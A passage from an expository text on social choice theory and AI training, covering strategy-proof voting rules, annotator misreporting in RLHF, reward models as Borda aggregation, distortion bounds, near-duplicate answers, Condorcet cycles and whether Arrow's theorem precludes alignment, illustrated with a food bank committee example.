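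A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two plans is strategy-proof, because a vote for the plan you like less can only help it win. With three or more plans, every non-trivial voting system that does not use chance has situations in which someone can gain by misreporting. Gibbard (1973) confirmed this conjecture in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the result for rankings.

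The theorem assumes that the rule picks a single winner without using chance, that at least three alternatives can win, and that voters may hold any ranking. Under these assumptions, every strategy-proof rule has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

The proof turns such a rule into one that Arrow's theorem covers. Suppose every plan can win and nobody ranks two plans equally. If A wins, and one member changes their ranking without moving any plan from below A to above it, A must still win. To see why, suppose B won instead. If the old ranking put B above A, someone who really held it would gain by reporting the new one. If the old ranking put A above B, the new one does too, so someone who really held the new ranking would gain by reporting the old.

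A plan therefore wins if everyone puts it first, because it wins on some profile and moving it up cannot make it lose. If everyone prefers A to B, then B cannot win. Otherwise, moving A to first place and B to second in every ranking would leave B the winner, even though everyone puts A first.

These facts are enough to build a collective ranking. We compare A with B by moving both to the top of everyone's ranking, keeping each person's order of the two, and seeing which one the original rule picks. Reordering the plans below them cannot change the winner, so independence holds. Weak Pareto holds too. Cycles cannot occur, because if three plans move to the top together, one of them wins, and that plan also beats each of the other two separately. Arrow's theorem therefore applies, so the collective ranking has a dictator. The original rule's winner always comes first in this ranking, so it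 is always the dictator's favourite.

Gibbard's own theorem applies not only to rankings but to any procedure without chance in which each person chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome, such as grading, bidding or handing out points. If at least three outcomes are possible and there is no dictator, some people will have no action that is best whatever the others do. Under approval voting, for example, a member who ranks A first, B second and C third should approve only A if the contest is between A and B, but both A and B if it is between B and C. Neither ballot misreports the member's preferences, but the member has to guess how the others will vote to choose between them.

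Adding up utilities has the same weakness. On the members' honest scores from 0 to 10, B beat A by 47 to 30. If one ABC member cuts B's score from 9 to 0, B still wins with 38. If a second does the same, B drops to 29 and A wins.

### Rules that resist manipulation

One way to prevent misreporting is to restrict preferences. If they are single-peaked, the committee can ask each member only for a favourite and choose the median, which here is A. A member whose favourite lies to the right of the median can move the median only by reporting a favourite to its left, which makes the result worse for that member. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with first showing this. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that if members report only their favourites, every strategy-proof rule that treats members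 alike and never chooses an option when another is better for some and worse for none must choose the median of their reports and some fixed phantom votes.

Taking the average doesn't protect against exaggeration. Suppose three members want to reserve 10 crates for small pantries and two want to reserve 40. The average is 22, but if one of the two asks for 100, it rises to 34. The median stays at 10 whatever those two ask for.

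Choosing the median is a less reliable guard against misreporting when a committee decides several issues at once. The committee can take a separate median for each issue if members' views on one do not depend on the others. But Kim Border and James Jordan proved that, for a standard family of preferences, if the issues interact even slightly, dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that always chooses a unanimous favourite.

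Another way to discourage misreporting is to use chance. Under random dictatorship, a member's report matters only if the draw picks that member, who then gets the favourite they reported, so no one gains by lying. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules in which either only one person affects the result or only two fixed alternatives can win. The committee could, for instance, draw two plans at random and take a majority vote between them. But if everyone ranked the plans ABC, B would still win a third of the time. Random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that never chooses a plan when everyone prefers another.

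Random dictatorship is bad at finding compromises. Here it picks A three times in five, and the members' utilities add up to 36.8 on average. Always choosing B would give 47, so the committee loses about 22 per cent of that total.

A committee might also accept a rule that members can manipulate in principle, if working out how is too hard. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that under instant-runoff voting, when the number of candidates is unlimited, it is NP-hard for a single voter to find a false ranking that makes a chosen candidate win. This is weak protection, because the committee's own profile may still be an easy case. With three plans, a member can try all five false rankings. In Toby Walsh's experiments with instant-runoff voting, a program could almost always find a successful manipulation, or prove that there was none, quickly. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved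 that, unless a rule is very close to one that nobody can manipulate, a random false ranking on a random profile succeeds too often for hardness to be a safe defence.

Not knowing the other ballots probably protects a committee better. An ABC member who reports ACB takes a risk if C might be popular.

### Exaggeration in AI training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using a reward model, the annotators who compare answers are like voters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, its scores rank answers as the Borda rule would.

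The committee's trick therefore also works for annotators. If five annotators with the committee's rankings compare every pair of answers A, B and C, B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 60 per cent. If one annotator whose true ranking is ABC falsely marks C as better than B, B drops to 60 per cent and ties with A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that developers should consider such annotators when choosing incentives, samples and aggregation rules.

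Annotators can also exaggerate how much they care about a quality. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example with two annotators, one who cares only about detail and one only about clarity. A balanced answer scores ½ on both qualities, for a total value of 1. A detailed answer scores ¾ on detail and 0 on clarity, for a total of ¾. If the annotator who wants detail pretends to dislike clarity just as strongly, the balanced answer's total falls to ½ and the detailed answer wins, which raises that annotator's benefit from ½ to ¾. In a more extreme example, one annotator destroys nearly all the benefit to everyone else by claiming to care about a quality that matters to nobody.

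Preventing misreporting can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with *k* annotators, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. Suppose five annotators each have a different favourite answer, which they value at 1, and share a second choice, which they value at 0.99. They value all other answers at 0. The shared choice has a total value of 4.95, but a dictator, whether fixed or chosen at random, always picks their own favourite, which has a total value of 1.

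They avoid this worst case by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much each annotator cares about each quality, then takes the median for each quality. To allow for estimation error, it chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. Annotators may still gain a little by misreporting, but quadrupling the number of comparisons per annotator halves the limit on that gain. The method requires a model that can adjust each quality independently. The food bank's plans don't allow this, since delivering more food means sharing it less evenly, and a chatbot can't make an answer both longer and shorter.

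The paper also claims that the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. This seems to hold only if opinions are spread evenly around their average. If 60 per cent of annotators slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −1, and 40 per cent love them, with a weight of 10, the average weight is 3.4, but the median is −1 however many annotators there are.

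### Measuring the cost on real preferences

A worst case is a poor guide to typical losses. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated typical losses from people's actual choices. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options and summarise its behaviour as an *impact*. For each choice, they subtract ½ from the probability that the model chooses the first option, then multiply the result by the difference between the options' features. The impact is the average of these products over all choices.

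Suppose the food bank's software only chooses between A and C. A scores 8 points higher than C on food and 8 points lower on evenness, so always choosing A has an impact of (4, −4), always choosing C has (−4, 4), and tossing a coin has (0, 0). Someone who gives food a weight of 0.75 and evenness a weight of 0.25 gets a welfare of 2 from always choosing A and −2 from always choosing C. The achievable impacts form a convex region and welfare is linear in the impact, so a search for the highest total welfare cannot get stuck at a local optimum.

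This structure allows more strategy-proof rules than Gibbard's theorem does, because everyone's preferences must be weighted sums of the same features. In *voting by issues*, people say which option they prefer in each choice but not how strongly, so they cannot exaggerate. An extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to pick it. A majority vote on every choice is one such rule. Random dictatorship is another, because it picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote. A single model can match the average effects of random dictatorship as closely as desired by varying its answers.

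Ordinary RLHF amounts to random dictatorship if the mix of choices is the same in training and use, each annotator labels the same share of every kind of choice, and annotators always pick the option they prefer. The usual statistical model instead assumes that someone with a slight preference for an answer picks it only, say, 60 per cent of the time. If one of five equally weighted annotators picks it every time, the answer's overall share rises by 8 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating like this always benefits the annotator, and that exaggerating more benefits them more. If everyone does it, the data no longer reflect how strongly people feel, and the result approaches random dictatorship.

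Wojtowicz and colleagues find that RLHF can be strategy-proof when annotators always pick the option they prefer, although the false vote for C over B worked with just such annotators. The results differ because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the finished model chooses between pairs with the probabilities fitted in training. An annotator who falsely reports preferring C to B then makes the model choose C over B more often, which leaves that annotator worse off. If developers train the model to give only the top-scoring answer, this penalty disappears, because the model never produces C. The finding therefore doesn't cover the way developers often use reward models.

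The table shows how much total welfare random dictatorship loses compared with the best possible model, counting a coin toss as zero. The margin is the average gap between the majority's and the minority's share, so 60 points means an 80–20 split. The last column shows how often the researchers' model of each person correctly predicted that person's other choices.

| Preferences about | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Choices predicted |
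|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

Random dictatorship kept 74 per cent of the best possible welfare in the chatbot data, which come from 2,387 annotators. The worst-case limit for that many people is about 0.04 per cent. The method can do far worse than it did here when a few people feel strongly and most weakly prefer the opposite, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find that pattern in these data. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good and disagreed about how much they mattered.

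The food result is closest to the food bank's problem, but it comes from only 19 people connected with one food-rescue organisation. The trolley figure is the least reliable, because the model behind it predicts 60 per cent of choices, and what looks like disagreement may be noise. All four figures are also calculated by adding up utilities across people, which assumes that those who choose more consistently care more.

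Strategy-proofness may involve a smaller loss than the table suggests, because the researchers did not measure majority voting on each choice. If ten people feel equally strongly and split 8 to 2, following the majority every time gives a total of 8 − 2 = 6. Following it 80 per cent of the time gives 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.6, which is 40 per cent less.

### When to worry, and what to look for

To misreport strategically, a person must care about the finished model, have some idea of how the data affect it, and supply enough data to influence it. A contractor paid to compare answers for a model they will never use has little reason to misreport. Tiredness and lack of expertise are more likely problems, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives both as common causes of poor annotations.

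The risk of misreporting is greater in a committee of five, or when pay or influence depends on the answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast, and online workers who invent experience to get better-paid tasks. Products that learn from their users are also at risk. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a few hundred pieces of feedback from ordinary users can cause lasting changes in a model's behaviour for everyone.

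When answers can later be checked against the facts, developers can reward accuracy. Hao and Duan study workers who judge statements about traffic, which road sensors later confirm or refute. Their method gives more weight to workers who have been right before, and they prove that workers then do best by reporting honestly. The total loss compared with relying on the most accurate worker grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds multiply it by ten. If developers take the median of the workers' reports instead, the loss can grow a hundredfold. The method doesn't work for preferences that can't be checked, such as which of two poems someone prefers.

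Annotators can legitimately differ on matters of taste, so disagreement alone is not evidence of lying. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends mixing in questions that have a near-certain answer and look like all the others. In its experiments, these revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks did. Such questions should catch careless annotators, but a strategic annotator can answer them honestly and lie only where lying benefits them.

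Exaggeration may show up as too much consistency. When the kidney survey repeated a question, people changed their answer 6.9 per cent of the time. An annotator who never wavers over hundreds of close calls might be exaggerating, or might just have firm views. On the committee, an ABC member may be misreporting if they move C above B only in weeks when B is likely to win. The food bank could not detect this from a single ballot, since ACB is a reasonable ranking, so it would have to keep and compare ballots over many weeks.

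## Training a language model on human comparisons

Developers who train a language model on human comparisons must combine many opinions into one score, even when every annotator is honest. The standard statistical method for doing this is also a voting rule when annotators disagree.

Suppose the food bank wants a language model that recommends a plan each week. Annotators compare three answers, which recommend plans A, B and C. 60 per cent rank the answers ABC and 40 per cent rank them BCA, the same split as on the committee of five.

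### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a model that already writes fluent answers. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that an answer *y* with reward *r*(*y*) beats an answer *z* with probability

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>).

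If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer wins 73 per cent of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88 per cent if its reward is higher by 2. To fit the rewards, developers minimise the sum of −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) over all comparisons, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice the reward model is a neural network that reads the prompt and the answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

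Finally, developers train the language model to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × drift from the starting model.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. The model with the best balance of reward and drift penalty gives each answer *y* its starting probability multiplied by *e*<sup>β*r*(*y*)</sup>, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

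On the food bank's data, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. If the starting model gives all three answers the same probability, training with β = 1 raises B's probability to 51 per cent and A's to 38. With β = 10, the model recommends B 95 per cent of the time, although most annotators prefer A. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't avoid this, because it is equivalent to RLHF under idealised conditions, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

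### Why the rewards follow the Borda rule

The table shows the percentage of annotators who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

An answer's average win rate is its Borda score divided by the most points it could get, so B's 7 points out of 10 become 70 per cent.

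The proof that the rewards follow the same order assumes that developers have unlimited data, that annotators compare every pair equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. For two answers *y* and *z*, let *p* be the share of annotators who prefer *y*, and let *d* = *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*). This pair adds −*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*) to the loss. The derivative of this term with respect to *r*(*y*) is σ(*d*) − *p*, the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best fit, these derivatives sum to zero over all the answers compared with *y*, so the predicted average win rate of every answer equals its actual one.

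Let *f*(*t*) be the average of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over all answers *z*. If we count each answer as tying with itself, which doesn't affect the order, the average win rate of *y* is *f*(*r*(*y*)). The function *f* is the same for every answer and increases with *t*, so of any two answers, the one with the higher win rate has the higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. A version of the equation also holds under a common adjustment that penalises large rewards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that this penalty adds a multiple of *r*(*y*) to the predicted win rate, so the total still increases with the reward.

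The fitted rewards imply that 58 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do. No three rewards could reproduce the whole table. A beats B and C by the same margin, so B and C would need equal rewards, yet B always beats C. The fit spreads the error over all three pairs and gives B the highest reward.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developers want. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues discuss a profile with the same structure, in which people rank colours, in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), and argue that the model should return the majority's favourite. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable, which critics think rewards blandness. Maskin defends the rule on the grounds that C's place in a ranking is evidence about strength of feeling. That defence seems weaker here than on a committee,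 since C may be in the data only because a program happened to generate it.

The result also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. If annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A gets the highest reward. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that real pipelines may show annotators too many answers of some kinds, such as long or controversial ones. The developers may then be using a different voting rule than they would with evenly sampled pairs.

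Many developers instead reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's choice before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the model now learns to recommend A. The rule treats a 51 per cent majority the same as a 99 per cent one, so it discards the evidence that everyone prefers B to C.

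### Near-duplicate answers

The language models that write the answers for comparison tend to repeat the same few answers in different words. Suppose the data contain several paraphrases of the answer that recommends A, and annotators choose between them at random.

| Versions of A | Average win rate of each version | Average win rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 57% | 60% |
| 3 | 55% | 55% |
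| 4 | 54% | 52% |

With four versions of A, each has a higher reward than B, although no annotator has changed their mind. The extra versions add more comparisons that B usually loses. Developers can easily delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to find.

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving each answer a weight. They represent answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. If A, B and C take up equal parts of the space, the four versions of A together get one third of the total weight, and B leads again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough paraphrase then hardly changes any reward, provided that people's preferences change gradually with distance.

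In the experiment, language models wrote answers to a single prompt and also acted as the annotators. Adding near-copies of answers changed the standard rewards much more than the weighted ones. This supports the theory, but one prompt and artificial annotators are weak evidence of how much duplicates distort large human datasets. The weighting also depends on the chosen measure of distance between answers. A program may rate two answers as almost identical because they differ only by the word "not", even though they give opposite advice.

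### Reversing a unanimous preference

If a reward model can give each answer any score, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score, because it wins the direct comparison and is preferred to any third answer at least as often as the other is. Real reward models have a limited number of parameters, so this guarantee can fail.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Developers get such a reward if they take a finished language model, keep its internal features as they are, and train only a final layer on the comparisons. A simpler example by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, translates easily into delivery plans:

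| Plan | Food | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 |
| Y | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 4.99 | 5.01 |

Every annotator gives evenness twice the weight of food, so everyone ranks the plans X, Z, Y. Suppose the reward must also be a weighted sum of food and evenness, with the squares of its two weights adding up to 1. X has about 1 point more food than either Y or Z, so a high weight on food makes the choice of X in both comparisons much more probable. Y and Z differ by only a hundredth of a point on each objective, so ranking that pair correctly hardly reduces the loss. The best fit therefore puts almost all the weight on food and scores Y above Z.

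Developers don't usually fix the size of the weights, but disagreement among annotators also limits it. When some annotators prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X, a large gap between the two rewards gives one group's choices a very low probability. The weights therefore stay small, and fitting puts the limited weight where it reduces the loss most. In Ge and colleagues' proof, two groups of annotators disagree about most pairs of six answers but agree about one pair, and the fitted reward ranks that pair in the opposite order. The result holds for Bradley–Terry and a wide range of other loss functions.

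Majority labels don't help, because any rule that produces a weighted sum and uses only majorities sometimes reverses a unanimous preference, as Ge and colleagues prove. They propose a rule called Leximax Copeland, which uses majority wins but must respect every unanimous preference. When the majorities form a ranking that some weighted sum can express, the rule returns that ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy found that a more flexible reward can still contradict a unanimous preference. This can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. They treat each voter as a written principle, such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm", which makes unanimity more likely than with hundreds of annotators. An answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another could still get a higher reward. They also found a possible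 remedy, which is to compare answers whose differences all have the same size and point equally often in every direction. Weighted sums then respect unanimity under their assumptions, though they can still contradict a consistent set of majorities.

These proofs construct special cases and don't show how often reversals happen in practice. The reversed answers in those cases have nearly identical features, so many reversals may do little harm. The exceptions are answers where a small change matters a lot, such as a wrong digit in a medicine dose.

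### What comparisons reveal about strength of preference

Suppose two answers each win half of the comparisons. The annotators may all be indifferent, or a quarter of them may prefer the first answer so strongly that they always pick it, while the rest slightly prefer the second and pick it two times in three. In the second case, the first answer wins 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 of the comparisons, but it may be far better on average. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover people's average rewards.

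Inconsistent choices still give some information about how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(η × (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))), where η measures how closely choices follow utility. At η = 0, every choice is a coin toss. At η = 4.6, a person choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the worst only 1 per cent of the time.

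The committee's utilities show how this can help. On a scale from 0 to 1, each ABC member values A at 1 and B at 0.9, and each BCA member values A at 0 and B at 1. With η = 4.6, an ABC annotator picks A over B only 61 per cent of the time, because the two utilities are so close, but a BCA annotator picks B 99 per cent of the time. A therefore wins only 37 per cent of its comparisons with B. B also easily beats C, so almost any sensible rule recommends B, which has the highest total utility. If annotators always picked the answer they preferred, A would win 60 per cent of its comparisons with B, and the results would no longer reflect how strongly each annotator preferred one answer to the other.

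*Distortion* measures the loss that remains. It is the highest average utility that any allowed model could provide, divided by the average utility that the trained model provides, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D*(η) = (η/2) × (1 + *e*<sup>−η</sup>)/(1 − *e*<sup>−η</sup>),

which is close to η/2 when η is large.

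The reason is that slight preferences affect win rates more, relative to their size, than strong ones do. At η = 4.6, a very small difference in utility changes the chance of winning by 1.15 times that difference, but the largest possible difference, 1, changes it by only 0.49. The ratio of these numbers, 2.34, is *D*(4.6). In the worst case, a small minority gives one answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while everyone else gives that answer 0 and the others a tiny positive utility. With the right group sizes, comparisons between any two answers split 50–50, although the minority's answer is 2.34 times as good on average as any other. The data don't distinguish this answer from the others, so a method choosing among many answers will almost certainly miss it.

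*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches this optimum. It trains a model whose answers win or tie on average against those of any other allowed model, so without a drift penalty its target is a maximal lottery. The trained model at least ties with the best possible model, and slight preferences can outweigh strong ones by a factor of at most *D*(η), so its average utility is at least 1/*D*(η) of the best model's.

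Without the drift penalty, RLHF picks the Borda winner, which may lose to the best answer in a direct comparison. The proof therefore compares both with the average answer in the data. Each comparison contributes a factor of *D*(η), so the upper limit on the distortion is *D*(η)², which is of the order of η². Gölz and colleagues also found cases where the distortion is about η when η is large, so RLHF's worst case lies between the order of η and the order of η².

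| Chance of picking the worst answer over the best | η | Nash learning's worst case | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

A limit on drift makes RLHF's worst case much worse, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with η. In the example behind this result, nearly all the comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The drift limit keeps that answer rare, so RLHF favours one of two others based on how each fares against the popular one. One gets a slightly higher reward because a tiny minority loves it, although the other has a far higher average utility. Nash learning's guarantee still holds here. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, even at a fixed η.

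The exponential result relies on comparing answers that are very different from those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers match the starting model's, and developers often collect comparisons of their own model's answers.

### How often majorities cycle

Under the assumption just used, each person's choices fit a Bradley–Terry model, but the choices of a mixed group may not. If the group's majorities form a Condorcet cycle, no reward can even rank every pair as the majority does. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through a cycle of three answers in which each beats the next by two to one. To fit these shares, each answer's reward would have to exceed the next one's by log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps would then add up to 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle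 must add up to 0.

They also argue that a reward model with richer features can make the problem worse. A model that cannot distinguish two of the answers treats them as one, so the cycle does not arise. In their tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a medium number of features often gave the lowest loss. But cycles alone cannot explain this. A fully flexible reward could ignore the additional features, so its best possible loss would never rise as features were added. The increase in loss must come from restrictions on the reward or from imperfect training.

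Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. With *n* answers and at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − *c*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sup>−*c*<sub>2</sub>*n*</sup>, where the positive constants *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> depend on the number of annotators and the range of the weights described below. A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many answers make one about ten times less likely. With only three answers, about 6 per cent of all possible mixes of the six rankings produce a cycle.

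The proof assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently from a *Luce model*. Each answer has a positive weight, and an annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits, so even the worst answer has a reasonable chance of beating the best. That assumption is doubtful if some answers are nonsense.

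In this model, the share of the whole population that prefers *y* to *z* is the weight of *y* divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population's majorities follow the weights and cannot cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a handful of annotators is a small sample. For a fixed list of answers with different weights, they become rare as developers ask more people. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to treat the majority of three annotators as settled, but it is weak evidence that society's preferences are cyclic. For society's preferences to cycle, people must disagree in a more structured way, as Dora, Eli and Fay do.

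### The designer's options

If the penalty for drift is weak and annotators always pick the answer they prefer, the main options lead to different recommendations from the same 60–40 split.

| Method | What the model recommends |
|---|---|
| RLHF | B |
| RLHF on majority labels | A |
| Nash learning | A |
| One reward model per group, drawn at random by group size | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Personalisation | A to some users, B to others |

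Nash learning has the strongest theoretical support. Developers train a network to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model against versions of itself. In controlled experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that it followed majorities, handled cycles and ignored irrelevant options better than standard RLHF did. Liu and colleagues add that it preserves minority views because it gives several answers in a cycle, but this holds only when there is no Condorcet winner. Here 60 per cent of annotators decide every recommendation, and 51 per cent would be enough. Like maximal lotteries, Nash learning handles exact copies, but near-duplicates can still change its result. If annotators split evenly between A and B, a paraphrase of A that 50.1 per cent prefer to B can receive all the probability.

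Developers can instead fit several reward models. One approach sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward to each group, and trains the language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. This requires comparable scores across groups and enough data from each annotator to assign them to a group. Halpern and colleagues describe another approach, which fits a small set of rewards whose combined choices reproduce the observed shares, without sorting annotators. On the food bank's data, a reward that ranks the plans ABC with a weight of 0.6 and one that ranks them BCA with a weight of 0.4 would reproduce the shares exactly. The finished system can show users several answers, look for a consensus, or draw one of the rewards at random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives some evidence that such mixtures can be recovered from pooled data.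 It found separate, consistent orderings behind choices that looked cyclic when pooled, but the choices came from language models, not people.

A cheaper change is to collect at least two comparisons from each annotator and record that they came from the same person. If a population splits 50–50 over a pair, asking each person about it twice would show whether people are indifferent or disagree. Indifferent people would repeat their answer half the time, while people with strong views would almost always repeat theirs. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions on the form of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences, so developers could maximise any measure of welfare they chose. In a related model, asking people to choose the best of three answers reveals almost as much. The time annotators take to decide may also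 indicate how strongly they feel.

Gölz and colleagues show that the lower limit *D*(η) still applies to RLHF and Nash learning however many comparisons each person makes, because both methods ignore who made which choice. To do better, a method must use this information and sometimes choose an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. Developers might find such a choice hard to defend to the majority.

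Personalisation methods avoid much of the aggregation problem by learning a reward for each user. Since nobody supplies enough comparisons to train a separate model, these methods describe each user by a few numbers and estimate them from a handful of choices. This suits questions of taste, such as how long an answer should be, but not the food bank's plan, because all the pantries share the same vans. It also doesn't settle what the model should tell other people. Stanford's chapter gives the example of someone who doesn't want anyone to receive bomb-making instructions. Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting to each user may reinforce that user's existing views.

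Most of the evidence for these options is proofs and small experiments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between training methods and voting rules as not yet settled practice. For a developer who must keep a single reward, weighting duplicates and recording who made each comparison seem the safest improvements, because neither requires a new training method.

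### Finding out which rule a pipeline applies

The developers' description of their method is not enough to identify the rule. Two teams that both use RLHF can apply different rules if one reduces labels to majorities or samples pairs unevenly. The most direct test is to replace the annotators with simulated ones whose rankings are known. If 60 per cent of them rank three answers A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, a pipeline that gives B the highest reward is behaving like the Borda rule. If A gets the highest reward, the pipeline may be following majorities or may have compared A with B too often. Repeating the test with equal numbers of each pair can help distinguish these explanations. Adding four paraphrases of one answer then shows how sensitive the pipeline is to duplicates.

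With real annotators, developers can choose a few dozen answers, collect many labels for every pair, and check whether the rewards follow the average win rates or the number of majority wins. They can also measure how often the reward reverses a preference that nearly everyone shares, and distinguish real cycles from sampling noise by checking whether the cycles remain after more people have answered.

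The finished model needs a separate check because the drift penalty mixes the annotators' preferences with the starting model's tendencies. If the starting model recommends A 90 per cent of the time and B and C 5 per cent each, training with β = 1 raises A to 92 per cent and B to 7 per cent. A developer looking only at the finished model would conclude that the annotators favoured A. But training multiplied B's probability by 1.38 and A's by only 1.02, and these multipliers, rather than the final probabilities, follow the Borda order. Stanford's chapter describes the multipliers as proportional to the Borda scores, but only their order matches. The ratio of B's score to A's is 7 to 6 whatever the value of β, whereas the ratio of their multipliers is 1.36 at β = 1 and 21 at β = 10.

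Developers can estimate η from pairs in which one answer is as good as possible and the other as bad as possible. If annotators pick the bad answer with probability *q*, then η is log((1 − *q*)/*q*), and *D*(η) gives the best guarantee any method could offer from single comparisons. This works only if the mistakes come from weighing the two answers. Annotators who click at random raise *q*, which makes η look too small and the guarantee look better than it is, so developers should exclude these annotators first. Developers should also record who the annotators are and which pairs each group labelled, because the results reflect only those people's preferences, however well the rule is understood.

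## Do these theorems rule out aligning AI with everyone's values?

Developers can find out which voting rule their training method applies and replace that rule. Several researchers argue that no replacement would be enough, because aligning an AI system with everyone's values is mathematically impossible. They cite different theorems, each of which rules out something narrower than they conclude.

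### Arrow's theorem and RLHF

Mishra (2023) makes the most direct argument in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. RLHF must combine the preferences of several annotators. A democratic way of doing this should meet Arrow's conditions and treat all annotators alike, but no rule can do this when there are three or more answers to rank. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train AI through RLHF while respecting democratic norms.

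A democratic rule probably does not have to meet every one of Arrow's conditions, though the argument for impossibility assumes it must. RLHF, which under ideal conditions works like the Borda rule, counts all annotators equally and has no dictator. It violates Arrow's independence condition, but that does not make it undemocratic. Developers could also collect grades, or use a maximal lottery, which does not produce a full ranking.

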